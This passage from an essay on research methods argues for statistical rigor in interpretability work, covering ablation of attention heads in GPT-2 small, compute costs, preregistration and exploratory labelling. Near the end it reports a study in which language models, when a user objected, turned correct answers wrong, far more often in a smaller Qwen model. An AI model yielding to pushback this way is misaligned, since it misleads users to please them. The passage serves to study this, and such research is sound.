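All this may seem excessive for someone who is still working out what a model does. Exploration means trying many things quickly, and a false lead usually does little harm because the next experiment exposes it. Strict corrections make a researcher more likely to discard a real component. It is also hard to set a smallest effect of interest for a behaviour that nobody understands yet, and rules set too early can be bad ones, as Aamir and Bin Adil's threshold for individual attention heads turned out to be. Statistics also can't catch errors like the faulty ablation code that Huang found, so an hour testing the code may be more useful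 than an hour computing confidence intervals.

I accept most of this for large effects. If ablating a head halves the probability of the right answer on nearly every prompt, the first plot is enough to justify looking further. For small effects, the claim that the next experiment will expose a false lead is much weaker, because an underpowered follow-up usually fails to detect an effect whether or not it is real.

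Compute is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, at least for small models. Huang's whole experiment on GPT-2 small, including the held-out prompts, both sets of 1,000 controls and the addition task, ran in 199 seconds on a laptop without a GPU. With 500 examples per task, it took about seven minutes. The controls needed no further runs of the model because they reused the effects already measured for each head. Exact patching takes far more compute on a model with thousands of heads, where it is reasonable to reserve the full procedure for a few candidates.

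Exploratory work mainly needs clear labeling and a set of held-out prompts. Researchers can screen heads without correcting for multiple comparisons, try several output measures and follow hunches, provided that they report how many things they tried and call the result a list of candidates. A long list is often the right choice for small contributions, because researchers can ablate the candidates together and measure the joint effect on the held-out prompts. A few false candidates will dilute that effect but won't invalidate it.

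The stricter requirements should apply once someone claims that a particular small effect is real, specific or negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of debate about statistical practice, similarly describes committing to an analysis in advance as a way to separate confirmatory from exploratory work. It cites a comparison in which 96% of standard articles reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, for which journals review the plan before the results exist. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from selective reporting and how much from fewer false positives, but either would be a reason to treat unplanned findings with caution.

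Planning ahead also makes it harder to overlook a failed prediction. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that, at every model size, objections would turn correct answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers correct. The first rate was five times the second in Qwen-0.5B, but only 0.7 times the second in Qwen-14B. Because the prediction was on record, they reported that it was false.
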